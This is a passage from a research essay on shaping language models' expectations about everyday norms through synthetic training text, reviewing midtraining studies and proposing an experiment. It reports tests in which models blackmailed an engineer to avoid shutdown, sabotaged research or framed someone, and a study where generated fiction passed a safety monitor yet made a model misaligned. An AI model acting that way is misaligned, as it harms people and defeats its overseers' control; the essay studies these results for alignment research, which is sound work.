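The researchers also tried two sets of longer fiction, each making up 1% to 2% of the midtraining text. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a pleasant AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol, with conduct based on a list of good traits. Models trained on either set did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the targeted documents. The second set helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that character, so the model had learned something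 about the character but did not apply it to AIs in general.

Tice and colleagues suggest several explanations. The targeted documents resembled the test much more closely. Most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, so each page contains less information about conduct. And a small model may be unable to generalize from a loyal companion on a raft to how an AI should behave when someone threatens to shut it down.

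The second explanation is the most discouraging for a corpus of ordinary conduct, because minutes that mention in passing that everyone was present at 8:30 contain very little information about punctuality per page. But developers could compensate by using short documents. The model would also have to generalize much less, since someone who trains it on punctual meetings mainly wants it to expect punctual meetings.

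Even the successful documents had a narrow effect. Training on them barely changed the models' scores on five broad personality traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. So a corpus about punctuality may not also teach a model that people usually return what they borrow.

### Actions with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested conduct more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In this test, the model reads emails and decides what to send, so it has to come up with the blackmail itself instead of picking it from a list.

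Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When a prompt gave the model email access and threatened its existence, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test of research sabotage, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

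One remedy was to change the expectations that models form in pretraining. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The best mix reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

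Many of these stories show an AI handling an ordinary but difficult conversation with a user, for example by staying calm or setting a boundary. They come closer to everyday conduct than anything in Tice and colleagues' main experiment, and they affected behavior in a very different situation. That seems to conflict with the failure of the *Huckleberry Finn* stories. Claude's base model is presumably much more capable than one with 6.9 billion parameters, which may help it generalize. The stories also narrate the character's thoughts, so they explain its conduct as well as show it.

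It is unclear which feature of the stories mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. The baseline model skipped this stage of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same amount of unrelated fiction would have changed the results.

The researchers got clearer evidence on the effect of including reasons by training a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4, on transcripts of chats and tasks. The first set used situations similar to the test and included only responses in which the AI behaved well. For the second, the AI wrote its responses with extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, and the researchers removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. In the third set, a user asks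 for advice about a situation in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
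| Situations like the test, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

These rates are not comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%, because the tests and the starting models were different.

Training on examples of good conduct without reasons achieved little, even though every example showed the AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and a model trained on advice that skipped this step had a misconduct rate of 19%.

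The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, such as by making the AI more open about what it was doing. Still, the difference between 15% and 3% is large, and the result for advice is consistent with it.

The kind of corpus described earlier, in which people arrive on time and nobody comments on it, may still be enough to correct a descriptive norm, because the model only needs to learn how often people do something. Kutasov and colleagues wanted a model to resist temptation, so it had to learn why one option was better.

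Plain scenes are less likely to affect what a model does when there is a reason to break a norm. A model trained on thousands of scenes of people waiting their turn may predict that people will wait, yet still jump a queue when its user is in a hurry. To change conduct as well as expectations, developers could put the reasons for norms in the kinds of documents where people actually give them. A hospital's induction guide might explain why a nurse can't go home until the next one arrives, and a parent might tell a child why it is unfair to push in. The scenes themselves could stay free of comment.

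### Larger models and harder tests

Attempts to extend these results have mostly found narrower effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of Tice and colleagues' study on a model about the size of o4-mini, which reasons step by step before answering. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

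On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. But on five of seven sets of chat tests, the copy trained on bad AIs did about as well as the one trained on good AIs, and on another it did better. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The three copies had similar average scores on tests where the model carried out tasks, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating.

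If good and bad examples have the same effect, the conduct they describe cannot be the cause. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the model more sensitive to alignment issues. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. A corpus about punctuality could likewise make a model more sensitive to arrival times without changing its estimate of how often people are late.

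Other kinds of document may still work, since OpenAI tested only one collection. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from documents that explained a whole set of values. Their improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's better attempts at a task. But their reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model less harmful, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions.

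*Model Spec midtraining* (2026) gives another reason to think that documents can help. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), it found that midtraining on documents about a model spec (a developer's description of how its model should behave) can influence what a model learns from later examples. This is useful because a few examples usually fit more than one rule. For example, someone who arrives early every day may be considerate or may just have an early bus.

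Baines and colleagues tested how robust this influence is. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter for sharing work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents describing one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, so the documents had determined which motive it followed.

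The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to show someone breaking the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described the charter accurately and said it preferred following rules to making a profit. So asking a model about a norm is a poor way to find out whether the model will follow it.

In another test, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with general descriptions of crews being chosen in line with them. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations without reasons did little, and Baines and colleagues found that descriptions without demonstrations did less than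 documents with both. A corpus meant to change conduct should probably include both.

These experiments have limits too. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once. The rule about trading crews is also new to the model, whereas punctuality appears often in its training text. Familiar norms might be harder to override with a few contrary examples, but existing text about those norms already contains far more than 2% contrary examples.

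Anthropic's assessment has also become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on situations like the test reduced misconduct on the test without improving results on broader audits. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that their successes with advice and stories are not yet typical.

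Synthetic text can also do harm even after screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data, mostly fiction and role-play, that passed a safety monitor but made a small model misaligned.

### Testing ordinary conduct

None of these experiments trained a model on large amounts of text about people following everyday norms and then checked its expectations. NormGenesis, the collection of dialogues about social norms, comes closest in its training data, but its tests measured whether replies were appropriate. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) moves from high-stakes AI conduct to a more specific value, compassion toward animals, and compares documents with question-and-answer pairs for teaching it.

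A proper test would compare several copies of the same model, each trained on the same amount of extra text about the same places and jobs. Punctuality can serve as an example, but the real corpus should cover at least a dozen norms.

| Copy | Extra text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | General web text | Shows what more training does by itself |
| B | Scenes in which 90% of arrivals are punctual | Tests ordinary conduct at a realistic rate |
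| C | The same scenes, but with 6% of arrivals punctual | Separates the conduct from the topic |
| D | Copy B's scenes, with some replaced by documents that give reasons | Tests whether reasons add anything |
| E | Documents that state the rule and the 90% rate, without scenes | Compares telling with showing |

Any fair test needs copy C as a comparison, and OpenAI's result shows how much it matters. Suppose copy A estimates that 70% of arrivals are punctual, copy B estimates 88% and copy C estimates 86%. Only 2 points of the 18-point difference between A and B would then come from the conduct in the scenes. If C had instead estimated 40%, the model would clearly have learned from what people did.

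The researchers would need to measure three things separately. First, they should ask each copy how often people are late and compare its answers with workplace records. Second, they should have each copy continue several hundred stories that begin before a meeting, and count who arrives on time. With 500 arrivals per copy and a rate near 90%, they could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. Third, they should give each copy a task in which it could break a norm itself, such as waiting for a shared printer while its user urges it to hurry. Copy B might improve on the first two measures and copy D on all three, which would fit what Kutasov and colleagues found about reasons.

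The researchers could measure how far the effects spread by writing scenes for a random half of the norms and testing the models on all of them. The norms without scenes should differ more from the training material than Tice and colleagues' textbook questions did. If training on punctuality and queueing improved estimates of how often people return borrowed books, developers could correct many norms with a modest corpus. Otherwise, they would have to cover each norm separately.

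The researchers should then give all the copies the same post-training and test them before and after it, because Tice and colleagues' results changed considerably at this stage, and a correction is useless if it disappears before release. They should also repeat the training several times for each condition to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Such an experiment need not be very expensive. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion synthetic tokens, and estimate that training each model from scratch cost about $35,000. Other researchers could start from one of their released models and add only a final stage. At the same price per token, half a billion tokens of synthetic scenes would cost about $250 per copy, and training on a billion tokens would use less than 0.2% as many tokens as building the original model did. Post-training would cost more than that. A small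 model might fail to generalize where a large one would succeed, so a negative result would need to be checked on a larger model.

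## Deciding how far to correct

If a model estimates how often people are late, its estimates should match the real-world frequency. Other tasks have different goals, and too much correction can make a model worse at noticing lateness or judging whether it matters.

### Where text frequencies work better

Gordon and Van Durme point out that some tasks depend on how people write. A parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence, benefits from knowing how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in text, not how often cats actually meow.

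In their other example, a program learns that John is a person. It could infer that he has skin cells, which is certainly true, but it would be more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere. People write more about jobs than about skin cells because they care more about jobs, so how often something appears in text is a rough guide to which conclusions are worth drawing.

The same applies to a chatbot's own writing, since a story shouldn't mention every breath a character takes. Ideally, a model would use real-world frequencies to decide what to believe and mention rates to decide what to say. Heavy reweighting of the training text interferes with both. A model trained with the weights from the crash example would greatly underestimate how often news reports are about plane crashes. For a model used mainly for writing, calibrating its stated estimates is safer than reweighting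 its training text.

### Common and approved

Many drivers speed, although people generally disapprove of it. Very few people donate a kidney to a stranger, and those who do are widely admired. Correcting for frequency would teach a model how common speeding and kidney donation are, but not what people think of them.

People usually approve of common behaviors. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common people think a behavior is and how appropriate they consider it, across 150 combinations of behavior and situation. The commonness ratings are impressions, so people may have partly based them on what they approve of, or based their approval on what seems common.

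### From "most people do it" to "it is right"

A model with accurate frequencies might still wrongly infer that a behavior is more acceptable because it is common. People do this to some extent. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that asked participants about behavior such as cheating on a test or wearing socks with sandals. Participants then learned that either 80% or 20% of the people in the scenario did it, and answered again. The table shows the average change in their answers, measured in standard deviations.

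| Belief | After hearing 80% | After hearing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Other people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people consider it moral | +0.47 | −0.11 |
| I consider it moral | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Participants mostly changed their minds about other people, which is reasonable given how closely commonness and approval go together. Their own moral views barely moved on average. They became slightly more accepting of common behavior that was unfair or unconventional, and slightly less accepting of harmful behavior and matters of taste.

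Other studies found a larger effect on people's own views. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, concluded that the frequency of a behavior consistently influences its moral status. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants found a behavior more acceptable when more different people did it, but the effect was statistically significant only for behavior that was neutral to begin with. Most everyday habits are neutral, so the inference from common to acceptable may be most likely for them.

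Models seem to infer what people should do from what people usually do, and to do so more strongly than humans. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, had seven models repeat an earlier experiment in which people judged whether someone who skipped a precaution before an accident was negligent. Human participants rated skipping the precaution 4.98 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took it than when 10% did. The models' ratings rose by 9.71 points. American courts are more cautious about this inference. In a 1903 case that Arbel quotes, Justice Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that it doesn't settle the matter.

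The cost of the precaution also affected the models' judgments about four times as strongly as people's, so the models may overweight any detail a scenario highlights. The percentages were in the prompt, and nobody seems to have tested whether training a model on accurate frequencies shifts its moral judgments in the same way.

Majority opinion can sway models too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" to accounts of personal disputes changed 11.6% of the models' verdicts. But merely retelling the accounts in the third person changed 27.3%, so some of the 11.6% may reflect instability rather than the influence of majority opinion.

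The opposite inference, from what is ideal to what is usual, would also be a problem. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 things, such as hours of television a day, the first number was on the same side of the average as the ideal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4's first number, averaged over ten runs, was between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 things, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day. For many things, such as lies told in a week, the ideal was zero, so any small number would count as leaning toward it.

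A second experiment avoids this problem. GPT-4 received the weekly hours that 100 people spend on an invented hobby, "glubbing," and a statement that the hobby was good or bad for health. Its first number again shifted toward the ideal, but it gave an accurate average when asked for one. This is another reason to ask a model for a frequency directly.

### What violations teach

As explained earlier, deleting most stories about violations would also remove evidence of the norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define norms in terms of sanctions, which are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. In their theory, a behavior is a norm if a community conventionally encourages it or discourages the alternative, even among strangers, regardless of how many people do it.

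A model can read explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, but it has to learn implicit norms from cases. People agree on what breaks an implicit norm but cannot state the rule precisely. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. A model can learn little about this norm from scenes in which everyone stands at a comfortable distance, and much more from a scene in which someone steps back from a stranger who has come too close.

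Reactions also show how strong a norm is and when it doesn't apply. Colleagues may tease someone who is five minutes late for lunch, but a hospital may discipline a nurse who is late to take over a shift. If nobody minds when a snowstorm delays a guest, the norm has an exception. A model trained only on punctual arrivals would learn none of this and might not recognize a breach when a user describes one.

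This is mainly a danger when developers delete or rewrite existing text. If they only add scenes of ordinary conduct, the training text will still contain plenty of breaches elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues note that language models already rate a candy wrapper on the floor as less likely to belong to someone than a cellphone. In 2016, researchers expected that it would be hard to give a cleaning robot this sort of common sense.

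The reactions need to be realistic as well. Rai and colleagues found that models with downloadable weights overestimated how wrong people would consider a breach, and overpredicted observers' anger by up to 27% and disgust by up to 16%. If such a model wrote the reactions in a corpus, a model trained on them could learn that minor lapses cause outrage.

### Keeping, removing or rewriting harmful text

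The best experiments on removing bad examples used toxic and dangerous text, which is very different from text about everyday lateness. Two of them found that removal alone can backfire.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the numbers the opposite way as the model generates text. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

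| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic before steering but easier to correct. With steering, a 10% share of 4chan text worked best, and larger shares worked less well but still better than clean text alone. Models trained on more 4chan text were also better at recognizing toxicity.

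Li and colleagues explain this in terms of entanglement. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy network, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity has a direction of its own, steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering still made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment also lacks a control with the same amount of harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit may have come from extra informal writing.

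In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) preferred to rewrite harmful text. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model turn harmful passages into explanations of the risks, refusals of harmful requests, or moral lessons. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixes, gave them safety training, and then trained them further on harmless math problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the math training.

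| Pretraining text | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers in harmful passages | About 8% |

Each row adds to the one before, so the gains might have differed if the researchers had added the material in another order. The evidence on side effects is also unclear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from refusing harmless requests, but its test of 300 such requests found no such loss.

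Both teams start from the view that post-training suppresses harmful behavior without erasing it, but they draw opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues would include raw toxic text so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough to suppress later. Maini and colleagues would rewrite most harmful text, or at least label it, before the model learns from it. Neither team tested the other's method, and they measured different things. Li and colleagues also did not check whether their method's advantage survives further training. Tice and colleagues' results suggest a third option, since removing most text about AI reduced misaligned answers.

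None of these experiments measured expectations about ordinary behavior, but they are a reason to keep many of the existing stories of violations when teaching everyday norms, and to add ordinary scenes. Paired scenes like NormDial's, where people follow a norm in one scene and break it in the other, could help a model distinguish the two.

### Whose ordinary life

A correction also needs to specify which population it describes. Suppose that 95% of households in a country keep their shoes on indoors. A model that gives 95% as the national figure is right, but if it predicts that every household keeps its shoes on, it will be wrong about the other 5%. A synthetic corpus can easily cause this error if the generator always picks the most common custom.

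Leaving the population unstated doesn't make a model neutral. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate behaviors without naming a society, three gave answers that most closely resembled their own answers for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. Yet the answers were not especially close to what Americans said in surveys. Among 90 societies surveyed, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity, depending on the model. Scenes that such a model writes about "people" may therefore present the model's version of American life as everyone's.

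Writing prompts in the local language raised the average correlation between the models' estimates and real differences among societies by only 0.04 to 0.12. None of the models recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when prompted in Arabic.

It is better to set separate targets for each group and name the group in the text. The reference data also have gaps. On average, 70% of the survey's participants in each society were students, so their answers may be a poor guide to how retired people greet their neighbors. National averages also hide minorities. Leibo and colleagues warn that aligning AI with a single set of values may mean imposing one group's values on others, and using a single picture of ordinary life carries a similar risk.

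### Choosing the mix

1. **Fix the use.** A model that estimates frequencies should match records. One that writes fiction may need little correction, and one that acts for people needs to know what they approve of as well as what they do.

2. **Set separate targets for frequency and approval.** Each target needs a named group and its own reference measurement. For speeding, traffic measurements could supply the first target and a survey of residents the second.

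3. **Vary the share of violations.** Developers could train copies on the same amount of added text, with violations making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the relevant cases. The 10% that worked best for Li and colleagues applies to small models and 4chan posts, and they advise finding the right share by experiment.

4. **Test recognition and conduct as well as estimates.** *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) offers a useful model. It asks "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" about the same dilemma. Developers should replace the last question with a task, because a stated intention is not conduct.

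| Test | Sign of over-correction |
|---|---|
| How often do people do this? | The estimate is above the recorded rate |
| Is it right? | The model treats harmless but unusual behavior as wrong |
| Did anyone in this scene break a norm? | The model overlooks a clear breach |
| Carry out this task | The model refuses a reasonable request because it departs from custom |

A model may learn to recognize an event best when the event is more common in the training text than in life. Suppose 10% of arrivals are late, but a model recognizes lateness better after training on text in which 20% are. Developers can keep late arrivals at 10% in scenes that show people arriving, and put the extra cases in advice columns or staff handbooks, which don't suggest how often lateness happens.

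For a separate program that only detects violations, arithmetic can correct the difference:

corrected odds = program's odds × (real odds of a violation / odds in training)

Suppose half the training cases were violations but 10% of real cases are. If the program gives a case a 60% chance of being a violation, the odds are 1.5. Training odds were 1 and real odds are 1/9, so the corrected odds are 1.5 × 1/9, or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. This assumes that real violations look like the ones in training. If the training violations were mostly dramatic and the real ones are mostly minor, the program will still miss many of them.
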